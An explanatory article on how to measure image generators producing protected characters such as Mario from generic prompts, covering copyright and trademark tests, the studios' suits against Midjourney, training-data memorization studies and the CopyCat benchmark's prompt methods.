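# Measuring when image generators produce protected characters that the user did not ask for

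## What counts as an unrequested character, and why it matters

An image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers train these programs on enormous collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, which is full of film, comic and video game characters. So a user who types "video game plumber", with no character in mind, may get Mario, a character owned by Nintendo. It is easy to show that this happens, but much harder to establish how often.

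Counting unrequested characters requires first deciding what the user asked for. A *named request* contains the character's name or a known alias ("Mario jumping over a pipe"). A *descriptive request* omits the name but describes one particular character's appearance in detail ("a short man with a moustache, blue overalls, white gloves and a red cap with an M on it"). A user who writes that either wants Mario or should expect to get him. A *generic request* names no character, and many different, unprotected images would satisfy it. For example, "a plumber in a video game" could be a woman with a blowtorch. An *unrequested reproduction* is a recognizable protected character in the output of a generic request.

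Whether a request is generic depends on what would satisfy the user. "Video game plumber" is generic because an original plumber would satisfy the user, even though most people who know video games will think of Mario at once. The phrase is an *indirect anchor*, a word or description that does not name a character but leads a model to draw a particular one. Some phrases are closer to requests for a specific character. "Protocol droid" sounds like ordinary science fiction vocabulary, but it is the Star Wars term for what C-3PO is.

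The distinction between requested and unrequested characters matters most to the user. Someone who asks for Darth Vader knows which character the image shows, but someone who asks for a mushroom for a video game may get a Nintendo character without realizing it, and may put it on a product. In the January 2024 Tom's Hardware article *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*, the Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann warned that a neutral prompt does not stop an image from infringing, and that the user could owe damages. Ignorance is a weak defence in copyright: a court held George Harrison liable for "My Sweet Lord" even though it accepted that he had copied an older song without realizing it.

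It matters to developers for another reason. The cheapest safeguard is a list of forbidden names, and a generic request contains none of them.

### From prompt to picture

A commercial image service usually runs several programs in sequence. A prompt filter may first check the user's text for blocked words or use a classifier to detect forbidden subjects. In many services, a language model then rewrites the text to add detail about style, setting and lighting, and the user may never see the rewritten version. This step can remove a character by replacing a famous mouse with an invented one, but it could also add a character if the model expands "plumber" into a man with a red cap and a moustache.

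The image model then generates the picture. In the common design, called diffusion, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps, each guided by the text. A number called the random seed sets the starting noise, so the same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture. Finally, an output filter may inspect the image and withhold it.

If *p* is the user's prompt, *R* the rewriting step, *G* the image model and *z* the seed, the picture is *G*(*R*(*p*), *z*). For a given prompt, the quantity to measure is the probability *q* that the character appears when *z* is random. If *q* is 0.1, the chance of seeing the character at least once in ten independent pictures is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A tester who makes many pictures will therefore find the character even where the typical user would not.

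Here, "the model" means *G*, the network that generates the image, and "the system" means everything between the user and the image, including filters and prompt rewriting. The two need separate terms because systems running the same model can respond differently to the same request. When Tom's Hardware asked for Mickey Mouse by name, ChatGPT refused and offered an original character, while Microsoft's Bing Image Creator drew Mickey, although both used OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Microsoft's Copilot assistant declined in writing to draw Mickey smoking a cigarette but showed four such pictures in the box below the refusal.

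The Decoder's *DALL-E 3 can generate copyrighted motifs without explicit prompt* makes a similar comparison using prompts that don't name a character. Microsoft's Designer produced SpongeBob SquarePants for "animated sponge" and Mario for "video game Italian", while ChatGPT produced unobjectionable images for the same prompts. But when a user called NLeseul asked ChatGPT for concept art of a plumber exploring mysterious pipes, it produced a mostly harmless figure in a red cap. The figure became Mario when NLeseul then asked for the character to look into the camera, so a test limited to the first exchange would have missed it.

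Operators can also change the system without changing the model. Warner Bros. Discovery's *Complaint* (2025) against the image company Midjourney alleges that Midjourney at first blocked its new video tool from animating many pictures of the studio's characters, then later removed the block. Because such changes can affect test results, each result needs a date and a version number.

### The demonstrations of January 2024

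The plumber became a standard example through *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, by the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film concept artist Reid Southen. Southen first gave an early version of Midjourney's sixth model prompts that referred to films such as *Avengers: Infinity War*, and the outputs were nearly identical to shots from those films. To find out whether a user could get a protected character without trying to, the pair then used prompts that named neither a film nor a character. They collected hundreds of recognizable characters over two weeks, then got similar results from DALL-E 3 through Bing.

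Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) includes the wording of eight Midjourney prompts, some of which describe a character more directly than others. "Yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" roughly describes the Minions of *Despicable Me*, and it produced them. "Popular 90's animated cartoon with yellow skin" is an indirect description of *The Simpsons*. "Man in robes with light sword", with a request for a movie screen capture, produced Luke Skywalker, and "black armor with light sword" produced Darth Vader and the Mandalorian. "Protocol droid from classic sci-fi movie" produced C-3PO and R2-D2.

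Of the three candidate prompts, only "animated toys", which produced the cast of *Toy Story*, is plainly generic. The other two are "popular movie screencap", which produced Iron Man, and the single word "screencap", which produced Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa from *Frozen*. Neither refers to any character. But a screencap is by definition a frame of existing footage, so a user who types the word has in a sense asked for a copy of something without saying what. An evaluator could reasonably treat these two prompts as a separate category.

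Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware then tried some of the same prompts, and some new ones, on six services. Some of his attempts produced protected characters and others did not.

| Service | "Video game plumber" | "Video game hedgehog" | "Outer space bounty hunter" | "Animated toys" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Mario | Sonic | One of four images clearly Boba Fett, another a different Mandalorian | Woody and Buzz Lightyear in one image |
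| Bing (DALL-E 3) | Mario | Sonic | No Boba Fett in numerous tries | R2-D2, an apparent *Cars* character, a vague Rex |
| ChatGPT (DALL-E 3) | Mario | Sonic | Generic | Generic, also on repeats |
| Google's search generator | Mario | Sonic and other hedgehogs | Clear Boba Fett | Apparently original, a few times Lego figures |
| Meta AI | Ordinary people in Mario or Luigi outfits | A real hedgehog with a game controller | One image vaguely like Boba Fett | Original |
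| Stable Diffusion XL | Mario | An ordinary hedgehog | No Boba Fett | Nothing recognizable |

Asking for a video game plumber almost always produces Mario across services, while asking for a bounty hunter produces a protected character less reliably, so an evaluator who tested only plumbers would get very different results from one who tested only bounty hunters. ChatGPT was the only service that blocked requests naming protected characters, but it still drew Mario and Sonic when the prompt did not name them. It refused to draw Peter Pan smoking, yet drew Mario with a pipe when asked for "video game plumber smoking".

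We can't calculate a rate from either test because neither reported a denominator. Suppose "hundreds" means 300. If Marcus and Southen made 600 images in their two weeks, half were hits; if they made 30,000, one in a hundred was. The prompts were also selected, because Southen found them by experimenting and the striking ones were published. Running "animated toys" a thousand more times would give a good estimate of *q* for that prompt, but we would learn almost nothing about prompts in general. Even a fair sample of test prompts would not measure the *incidence in use*, which is how often real users' own prompts produce a protected character they did not ask for. The English court in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* faced a version of this problem.

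Marcus and Southen did not claim a rate. They called comparable results with text generators "existence proofs", which show that something can happen but not how often, and thought that only experiments could determine the prevalence, perhaps only tentatively. An existence proof is still useful because it shows that protected characters can appear when users aren't looking for them.

Operators can also revoke outside testers' access at will. Midjourney banned Southen repeatedly, without refunds, and changed its terms of service to forbid attempts to violate intellectual property. DALL-E 3 later refused a prompt that had produced C-3PO for one user. Anyone repeating the experiments now would be testing different systems.

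### Recognition, similarity and confusion

People who look at these images tend to conflate three questions: whether the character is recognizable, whether the image copies too much under copyright law, and whether anyone would be confused about who is behind it. Meta AI's plumbers are a good example for separating these questions. They were photorealistic people in Mario's clothes, often of a different sex or race from Mario.

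Recognition depends on viewers, so an evaluator can measure it by showing the picture to enough people, asking what they see, and counting how many answer "Mario". In this kind of testing, the *judge* is the person or vision-language model (a program that answers questions about pictures) that identifies what the picture shows. Many judges would probably describe the Meta images as somebody dressed as Mario, and the evaluator has to decide beforehand whether that counts.

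*Substantial similarity* is the US copyright test of whether a work takes enough protected expression from another to infringe. It is narrower than recognition in one way, because copyright doesn't protect ideas, so anyone may draw a jumping plumber or a fast blue animal. In California's federal courts, a plaintiff must first show similarity in an objective comparison of the protected elements before a jury considers the overall impression. Meta's images include the character's cap and overalls but not his face or build, so lawyers could dispute whether they are substantially similar. A high recognition score would be evidence in that dispute but would not settle it.

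In trademark law, *likelihood of confusion* means that the relevant public would probably mistake the source, sponsorship or affiliation of goods or services. Courts assess it by weighing a list of factors. The issue barely arises for a picture alone on a screen, but it does arise when the same picture appears on a lunchbox or in an advertisement, and the answer may differ between those two uses.

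Recognizability, substantial similarity and confusion about who made an image can each occur without the others. Fan art of Mario can be recognizable and substantially similar even though no one who sees it thinks Nintendo made it. An original toy cowboy in a glossy computer-animated style may copy no protected character, but some viewers may still take it for a Pixar product. A test of recognition alone measures something real, but converting its result into a count of "infringements" takes two further steps that require information not found in the images.

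### When a character is protected

Copyright does not protect every character in a story. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about a man who built and sold replica Batmobiles, the federal appeals court for the western states set out a three-part test. The character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be defined clearly enough to be recognizable as the same character wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression. The court found that the Batmobile met this test. Boba Fett has a good claim to pass as well, though a stock bounty hunter in a dented helmet would fail.

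Warner Bros. Discovery appears to have drafted its complaint with this test in mind. The complaint repeats the formula that the characters have "expressive conceptual and physical qualities that make them distinctive and immediately recognizable" and lists those qualities, such as Superman's red trunks and the red S in its shield, or Scooby-Doo's teal collar with the initials SD. Lawyers wrote these lists to establish protection, but the lists would also serve fairly well as checklists for a judge who has to say why a caped man is Superman rather than a generic one.

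A character can also be a trademark if the public takes it as a sign of where goods or services come from, as with Mario on a game's packaging. Trademark protection can last as long as the owner keeps using the mark, whereas US copyright in older studio works lasts for 95 years from publication.

Copyright in a character therefore expires version by version. The Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie* (1928) entered the US public domain on 1 January 2024, so anyone may copy that black-and-white mouse. Features that Disney added in later works stay protected until the copyrights on those works expire, and Disney keeps whatever trademark rights it has in the mouse as a brand. ChatGPT made a similar distinction when Tom's Hardware asked for Peter Pan. It drew the character, who is in the public domain, but not in Disney's cartoon version. A judge who records only "Mickey Mouse" leaves out the version,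 which protection depends on. Any list of protected characters will also need revising as copyrights expire. For example, Superman first appeared in 1938, so the earliest version of him enters the public domain at the start of 2034.

Which characters count as protected also depends on licences. Disney and OpenAI announced a deal in December 2025 under which users of OpenAI's Sora video generator could make short videos with more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters. Where such a licence is in force, producing a licensed character is not a violation, whether or not the user asked for it, although the same image from a competitor's system may be one. Announced deals can change or end, so the evaluator has to check what is licensed, and for which product, on the day of the test. A licence for training data does not necessarily cover the characters that appear in it. Adobe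 told customers that it had licensed all the training data for its Firefly generator, and offered to cover corporate users' legal costs, but a photographer who licenses a picture of a toy Mario cannot grant rights to the character.

### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in federal court in California on 11 June 2025. It was the first case by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company, according to Radel-Cormann (2025), in *[US] Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*. Warner Bros. Discovery followed on 4 September. Earlier copyright suits against AI developers had mostly challenged the use of works for training. The studios emphasized the outputs, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) pointed out, so their exhibits are the closest thing to a public test set with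 money at stake.

The studios' own prompts are a weak test of unrequested reproduction, because only two of those counted here are generic, and both describe superheroes fighting. Disney and Universal show 31 of their own prompts beside the resulting images, in addition to eight borrowed from Marcus and Southen. Of the 31, 30 name a character, a title or a studio, including one that consists only of the word "Pixar" and produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* The exception is "Superhero fight scene", which produced Spider-Man. Warner Bros. Discovery present 21 image exhibits, all with character names in the prompts. Their introduction gives a separate, generic example, "classic comic book superhero battle", which produced Superman, Batman and the Flash.

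Plaintiffs pick the examples that make infringement obvious, and a faithful picture of Batman from a prompt that names him does this best. Their choice of examples is therefore not evidence that generic prompts rarely produce characters. The complaints also don't address consumer confusion. Both groups of studios say Midjourney's marketing falsely implies their endorsement, but they sue only for copyright infringement.

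The generic prompts may matter more to the legal theory than their number suggests. A subscriber who typed "Superhero fight scene" never chose Spider-Man, which makes it harder to describe the copying as the subscriber's doing and Midjourney as a bystander. The studios claim that Midjourney infringes directly, by making the copies itself, and secondarily, by contributing to what its subscribers do. In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability for internet providers in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Midjourney cited that decision in July when it asked the court to dispose of the contributory claim, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) reported. Midjourney argues that there is no evidence that it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's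 *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios answered that *Cox* still allows claims of intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

Midjourney's overall defence is fair use, the US exception for some unlicensed uses. It also argues that the studios have "unclean hands" because they use AI in the same way (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). By mid-October 2026 the court had consolidated the two suits, and Judge Kronstadt had not yet ruled on the motion on contributory infringement (PayAuthors, 2026, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*). On 29 September a magistrate judge had approved terms under which Midjourney must hand over the image and video data, including captions, behind versions 4 to 8 of its image model and behind its video model. Those captions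 could show whether pictures of Mario were labelled with words like "plumber" and "video game", which would help explain the anchor.

The missing denominator has also come up in the litigation. Midjourney wants the studios to disclose every prompt they ran on its service and the results, not only those that produced allegedly infringing images (Сизов, 2026, *Midjourney*, in Ukrainian). In June, the magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some data on their own use of AI but found Midjourney's broader requests irrelevant or protected as lawyers' work product, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Midjourney asked for a review of that ruling. A full log would show how many attempts it took to get the pictures in the complaints, but those attempts would be by lawyers trying to get characters such as Batman.

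## What memorization studies count, and why they miss characters

Computer scientists were counting copied images about a year before the video game plumber became a standard example. Their studies have denominators, which the 2024 demonstrations and the studios' complaints lack. They count near-copies of individual training images, which researchers call memorization or regurgitation. These rates don't measure how often generators produce protected characters, because a generator can draw a recognizable character without copying any one image.

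### Near-copies by pixel distance

The best-known method comes from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023). The team worked mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model with public training data. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training set, because a model is far more likely to memorize pictures that occur many times, and generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in all.

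To find the copies in this pile, they relied on the random seed. Different seeds normally give different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 images from one caption were nearly identical, the team treated them as a probable copy. They then compared the candidates with the training images, using the distance

ℓ₂(*a*, *b*) = √( Σ(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)² / *d* )

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the values at the same point in the two images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *d* is the number of values. Identical images have a distance of 0, and saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02. The team counted anything up to 0.15 as a copy.

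"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" found 94 copies in Stable Diffusion's output, or 109 including near-copies identified by eye. That is roughly one per 3,700 captions, and these captions were chosen because they were likely to produce copies. The same procedure on Imagen, a larger Google model, gave 23 copies from 1,000 captions. The team concluded that Imagen memorizes more, which may well be true, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the Imagen test used the 1,000 most duplicated captions and the Stable Diffusion test used the top 350,000.

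Few of the copies had much to do with characters. Of those from Stable Diffusion, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person, 17% showed products for sale and 14% were logos or posters.

The search for near-identical groups can miss a character even if the model draws it every time. Suppose a caption produces Mario in all 500 images, but he is running in one, driving in another, and asleep in a third. The probability *q* of getting Mario is then 1 or close to it, but the method finds nothing because no ten images are nearly identical.

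### Near-copies by fingerprint

A month earlier, *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) had used a looser comparison. It counted an image as replicated if it contained an object that "appears identically in a training image", apart from changes such as cropping or flipping. Its main tool was SSCD, a neural network that converts a picture into a list of numbers. SSCD's developers trained it to produce nearly the same list for a picture and an altered copy. Identical pictures get a similarity score of 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

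Somepalli and colleagues drew 9,000 captions at random from part of Stable Diffusion's training data, generated an image from each, and looked up its nearest match among 12 million training images. About 170 images, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5, the level above which the team saw a significant amount of copying. They regarded the figure as an underestimate because they had searched less than 0.6% of the training images. But captions from the training data may cause more copying than ordinary users' prompts, and the team noted that nobody had a reference sample of "typical" captions to correct for this.

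One of their examples looks a lot like an indirect anchor. When they added "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt, about 20% of the images contained one particular sofa from the training data. The phrase doesn't mention a sofa, but sellers of wall art presumably photographed many of their prints above that same one.

Fingerprints can also detect characters if the picture itself is a copy. The team's matches included a caption about a *Captain Marvel* poster, and the nearly exact film stills that Southen got from Midjourney would probably score high too.

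### What has changed since

Both sets of numbers are out of date, because they describe a model from 2022 and developers have since learned to remove duplicates from training data. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces much of the problem to the way early versions of Stable Diffusion encode the prompt, and reports that the problem largely disappears in version 2.1. Some memorization remains, since *Broken Memories* (2026) uses 219 prompts known to trigger it in that version. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) found that newer systems, including some trained on deduplicated data, still produced what he called template verbatims, in which most of a training image survives and some part of it varies. A detector has to mask the varying part to find them.

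Memorization studies still tend to test old models. *Broken Memories* uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, which are years behind the services that people use in late 2026. This is because, as *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, existing extraction methods depend on extra information such as captions, a searchable training set or several specially trained models. Outsiders have none of these for Midjourney.

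Researchers have also not settled on a threshold. *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses an SSCD score of 0.6. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large deduplicated dataset, removes images above 0.75 but reports false alarms even at that threshold, such as two bar charts with the same layout but different data that scored 0.92.

A fixed threshold is a problem because some kinds of picture resemble each other anyway. Nasr and colleagues found that in a dataset of tiny photographs, almost everything under a strict distance limit was blue sky or green landscape, so they instead tested whether an image was unusually close to its nearest training image, compared with the next closest ones. *ScoreDial* (2026) applies the same idea to SSCD. Its generated pictures of tyres score 0.59 on average against their nearest training image, which Somepalli and colleagues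 would have flagged, but the training pictures score 0.87 against each other, partly because the set includes mirrored copies. This is an early form of subtracting a baseline, but the baseline measures how much the training images resemble one another, not what a viewer would recognize.

### A Mario that passes every test

Take the friendliest possible case for a pixel detector. A generated picture shows Mario on a white background, filling 20% of the frame. The training set contains exactly the same drawing on the same background, but further to the left, so that the two figures don't overlap. The images then differ over 40% of their area. If the values there differ by 0.5 (a plausible figure for a colourful character against white), the distance is

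√(0.4 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.32

which is more than twice the limit of 0.15. To get under the limit, the two pictures could differ by that much over only 9% of their area. So the detector misses an exact copy of the drawing because somebody moved it.

SSCD would probably catch the moved drawing. Suppose instead that the generator draws Mario from behind, cycling through the rain with a bag of shopping. Anyone who knows the games would recognize him by his cap, overalls and build, but no training image shows this scene. If the closest training image scored 0.35, the picture would not be flagged at a threshold of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.75. That score is invented but realistic. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) gives an example in which the five closest references to a generated image score between 0.24 and 0.39.

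Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the character, but it would also flag many images that aren't copies. In *ScoreDial*'s set of interiors, training images score 0.28 on average against their nearest neighbour, so many of them must score above 0.3.

Size matters as well, because SSCD gives the whole picture a single fingerprint. Somepalli and colleagues explained the difficulty with an image that takes a car from one photograph and a tree from another. If *d* is the distance between fingerprints, then

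*d*(car photo, tree photo) ≤ *d*(generated, car photo) + *d*(generated, tree photo)

The two photographs have nothing in common, so their fingerprints are far apart, and the generated image's fingerprint can't be very close to both. It therefore can't properly show that the image copies from each. Comparing pieces of the images separately helps, and the team tried that too. *AMCR* (2025) describes the same problem with small logos, which a score for the whole image misses. Such a score would also miss a small Mario on a poster in a street scene.

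The detectors work as their designers intended, but a model learns what Mario looks like from thousands of different pictures and can draw him in situations that none of them show. Nasr and colleagues knew that the same is true of faces. Stable Diffusion generated an entirely recognizable photograph of Barack Obama, but its four nearest training images were all at a distance of more than 0.3, so the researchers did not count it as memorized.

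*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) studies a question better suited to characters, which is how many training images of a person or an art style a model needs before its own versions become recognizable. The answer depends on the number of pictures of the subject, even if they are all different. Deduplication removes repeated copies of one Mario picture but leaves the thousands of different ones, so I expect it to be much less effective against characters than against near-copies. For the same reason, a low memorization rate in a new model is weak evidence of how often it draws Mario. Benchmarks such as *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) instead check whether the character is recognizable, often with a vision-language model as the judge.

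### Two ideas worth taking from text

Studies of language models have the same focus on copying, but two of their methods carry over well.

The usual test for memorized text gives a model the start of a training passage, always takes the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), and checks whether the output continues the passage word for word. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test can miss memorized text. In one example, the output matched the passage for 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so the test recorded a failure. When the researchers instead sampled at random from the likely tokens, as chatbots normally do, each attempt had a 16.2% chance of producing the full passage.

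They therefore replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability, using the same arithmetic as for *q* and repeated pictures. If *p_z* is the chance of producing the passage in one attempt, they call the passage (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable when *n* independent attempts have at least a probability *p* of producing it once or more:

1 − (1 − *p_z*)ⁿ ≥ *p*, or equivalently *n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *p_z*)

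With *p_z* = 0.162, four attempts give at least an even chance of seeing the passage, and 17 at least a 95% chance. Hayes and colleagues recommend no values for *n* and *p* because the tolerable risk is different for a stock phrase and a credit card number.

The researchers also define a version that accepts any output close enough to the passage. For images, we can extend this to accept any output in which a judge recognizes the character, but that takes more work to measure. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so one pass through the passage is enough to calculate *p_z*. An image generator doesn't provide a probability that Mario will appear, so an evaluator has to generate many images and have them judged.

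*PrivacyGuard* (2025) includes the method in a toolkit for privacy audits. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that don't have to write from left to right, by multiplying the probability of each correct token at the step where the model fills it in.

The other approach is to measure how much models copy when nobody is trying to extract training data. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave chatbots 3,696 ordinary requests, such as writing a travel blog post about Rwanda. They measured how much of each answer consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appear on the web. The average was between about 7% and 15%, depending on the model. Only about 2.5% of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of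 1,000.

Several choices in this study would suit a test of image generators. The team subtracted text that the user had already supplied, just as an evaluator should not count a red cap against a model if the prompt asked for one. They repeated the analysis on more than 70,000 real conversations and found similar rates. They also measured human writers on the same kinds of task. The median person reproduced nothing by this measure, although the average for film reviews was above 7% because some reviewers had plagiarized. A similar test for characters would ask illustrators to draw a video game plumber, and I suspect that quite a few would include a red cap.

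Explanatory writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, so a single overall average depends heavily on the mix of requests. The same would be true of an average across image prompts for plumbers and bounty hunters.

Aerni and colleagues also tested whether the overlap came from memory or from stock journalistic phrases. They asked the models for news articles about events before and after their training data ended, and found almost twice as much overlap for the earlier events. A similar test should work for characters, because a model that draws a hero who first appeared after its training data ended cannot have learned him from pictures.

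### What a picture proves about training

A near-copy is strong evidence that the original, or a duplicate of it, was in the training data, but a recognizable character is much weaker evidence about any particular source. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (October 2026), Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay appeared to show that a model can produce a recognizable character without any training images of it. They got recognizable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader, Iron Man and SpongeBob from CommonCanvas-XL-C, a model trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated terms. They wrote that the training set contains no copyrighted imagery of these characters.

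The pictures show that a model with a licensed training set can still produce protected characters. I am less convinced that those characters were absent from its training data.

One possible explanation is the unusually high guidance, the setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program combines the two:

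*ε* = *ε*(no prompt) + *w* × [*ε*(prompt) − *ε*(no prompt)]

Alkhatib and colleagues set *w* between 10 and 20. *CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), which introduced this family of models, compared image quality at settings from 1 to 8. High guidance exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes, so it could turn a faint resemblance into a clear one. (It also pulls a memorized prompt towards its training image, which is why *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) gives the prompt's prediction a negative weight to prevent copying.) But guidance can't create a character from nothing, so the model must have got the red suit from another source. If the words "Spider Man" made no difference to the prediction, the term in brackets would be zero, and multiplying it by 20 would still give zero.

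Photographs of costumes and toys are the most obvious possible source of the characters. Gokaslan and colleagues collected their images from the photo-sharing site Flickr and selected them by licence, and a fan who photographs a friend dressed as Iron Man can release the photograph under a Creative Commons licence. Alkhatib and colleagues themselves suggest that some training images contain features of the characters. Their figures also include a "dataset instance" of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. The Iron Man image has a censor bar, which would make sense if it shows a real person in a costume. If "dataset" means the training set, these figures contradict the claim that the training set contains no such images.

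Such pictures easily end up in photograph collections. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an attempt to build a training set without any art, starting from ordinary camera photographs. In a sample of 10,000, 315 contained artwork such as tapestries, logos or sculptures, and 72 still did after filtering. At the unfiltered rate, about 800,000 of the roughly 26 million commercially licensed photographs behind CommonCanvas's "C" models would contain some artwork. The rate may well be different for Flickr photographs, and most artwork doesn't show Spider-Man, but a model doesn't need 800,000 pictures of him to learn what he looks like.

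The model also needs to connect the pictures with the name. Most of the Flickr photographs had no usable captions, so Gokaslan and colleagues used another model, BLIP-2, to write them. They expected this to remove names, and in their main example a picture of Snoopy became "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears". But the supplement to *CommonCanvas* (2024) shows BLIP-2 captions reading "an image of elsa from frozen" and "pikachu" repeated many times. Both BLIP-2 and the text encoder that turns prompts into numbers for the paper's CommonCanvas models had learned from web images. That encoder may already place "Spider-Man" close to descriptions of a red and blue suit. *Opt-In Art* avoids this by using a text encoder that never learned from images.

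I suspect that the characters' appearance came mostly from costume and toy photographs and that high guidance made them clearer. Gokaslan and colleagues released their captions, so an easy first check would be to search them for "Spider-Man". Another would be to generate a few hundred images at each guidance setting. Alkhatib and colleagues published two pictures per character, each from a different prompt, with seeds ranging from 1 to 123, but they did not publish a success rate.

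How a model came to produce a protected character may not matter much to the rights holder. Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues (2026) note in their research review, *Generative AI and intellectual property*, that a picture of a protected character may infringe even if it resembles nothing in the training data. An evaluator can likewise count characters without knowing how the model learned them.

Every prompt in the October 2026 paper named its character, so none of the pictures was an unrequested reproduction. Two years earlier, Gokaslan and colleagues had come closer to testing for these with prompts such as "ice princess" and "a teenage wizard with round glasses". The resulting figures resembled Elsa and Harry Potter, though less closely than those from Stable Diffusion 2. The researchers gave no counts. The wizard prompt is also a less fair test because it comes close to describing Harry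 Potter, while "ice princess" could fit many different women.

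## Writing requests that are really generic

Most tests of image generators count any prompt without a character's name as indirect. That puts a generic request like "video game plumber" in the same group as a 60-word description of Mario's face and clothes, so the resulting rate doesn't measure how often generators produce characters the user didn't ask for.

### How CopyCat finds its prompts

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, by Luxi He, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, introduced CopyCat, a test suite that covers 50 characters, including Mario, Batman, Elsa and Doraemon, from 18 studios and subsidiaries. To write their prompts, the team looked in two stages for words that make a model draw a character when the prompt leaves out the name.

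In the first stage, the language model GPT-4 wrote candidate keywords and descriptions. One instruction was to list 50 keywords that describe Mario's appearance or are "very related to Mario". Another was to describe his looks in about 60 words without using his name. The 60-word limit kept the descriptions short enough for Stable Diffusion, which reads at most 77 tokens.

In the second stage, the team ranked the candidates. One ranking uses the image model's text encoder, which turns words into a list of numbers called an embedding. If *g*(*C*) is the embedding of the character's name and *g*(*w*) is the embedding of a candidate, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

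*s*(*w*) = *g*(*C*) · *g*(*w*) / (‖*g*(*C*)‖ ‖*g*(*w*)‖)

The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The team expected high-scoring candidates to make the model more likely to produce the character. This ranking works for both keywords and whole descriptions.

Another ranking, for keywords only, counts how often a word occurs together with the name in a collection of documents *D*:

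*s*(*w*) = the number of documents in *D* that contain both *C* and *w*

The team ran this count on LAION-2B, a large set of image captions from the web, and on three collections of ordinary text. The idea is that a model learns to connect "plumber" with Mario if many captions contain both words. For comparison, the team also took the first few keywords GPT-4 listed when it always chose its most likely next token.

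The raw count favours common words. In an invented example, "hat" appears in a million captions, 2,000 of which mention Mario, and "plumber" appears in 20,000, of which 1,000 mention him. "Hat" has the higher count, but a caption with "plumber" is 25 times as likely to mention Mario. To measure how strongly a word points to one character, an evaluator should therefore divide the count by the number of captions that contain the word. The simple count did well for CopyCat's purpose, which was to find words that trigger characters.

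### What the prompts triggered

The main experiments used Playground v2.5, an open image model. It produced about 60% of the 50 characters when the prompt was just the character's name, and about 48% when the prompt was a 60-word description. The most effective keywords were those with the highest counts in the LAION captions. In a separate average over three runs, the CopyCat team got 19.7 characters from five such keywords and 21.0 from descriptions. Results varied by almost three characters between runs, so the two methods were about equally effective.

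The choice of description made a bigger difference. The team generated 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by the cosine score. The top-ranked descriptions produced 24 of the 50 characters (26 according to an appendix), and the bottom-ranked ones produced 16. Two evaluators could give GPT-4 the same instruction, test the same model, and report 48% or 32% depending on which descriptions they used. The headline figure is also 48%, so it probably comes from the top-ranked descriptions.

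The result for names is a useful upper limit. If a model can't draw Cuphead when a user asks for him by name, his absence from its other pictures is no evidence of a safeguard. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for everyday objects. It uses "coarse" prompts, such as "a table in a living room", to test what a model does by default, and "dense" prompts, which add one attribute such as a colour or material, to test what it can do when asked. A character test needs both results for each character. Compared with the names, the five caption keywords produced about two thirds as many characters, which is more impressive than 39% of the full list.

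### Prompts that researchers call generic

The CopyCat paper describes its findings as a mismatch between general prompts and specific outputs. That description fits its best-known example, "videogame, plumber", but not the 60-word descriptions. GPT-4 wrote those when told to describe a particular character, so they are descriptive requests.

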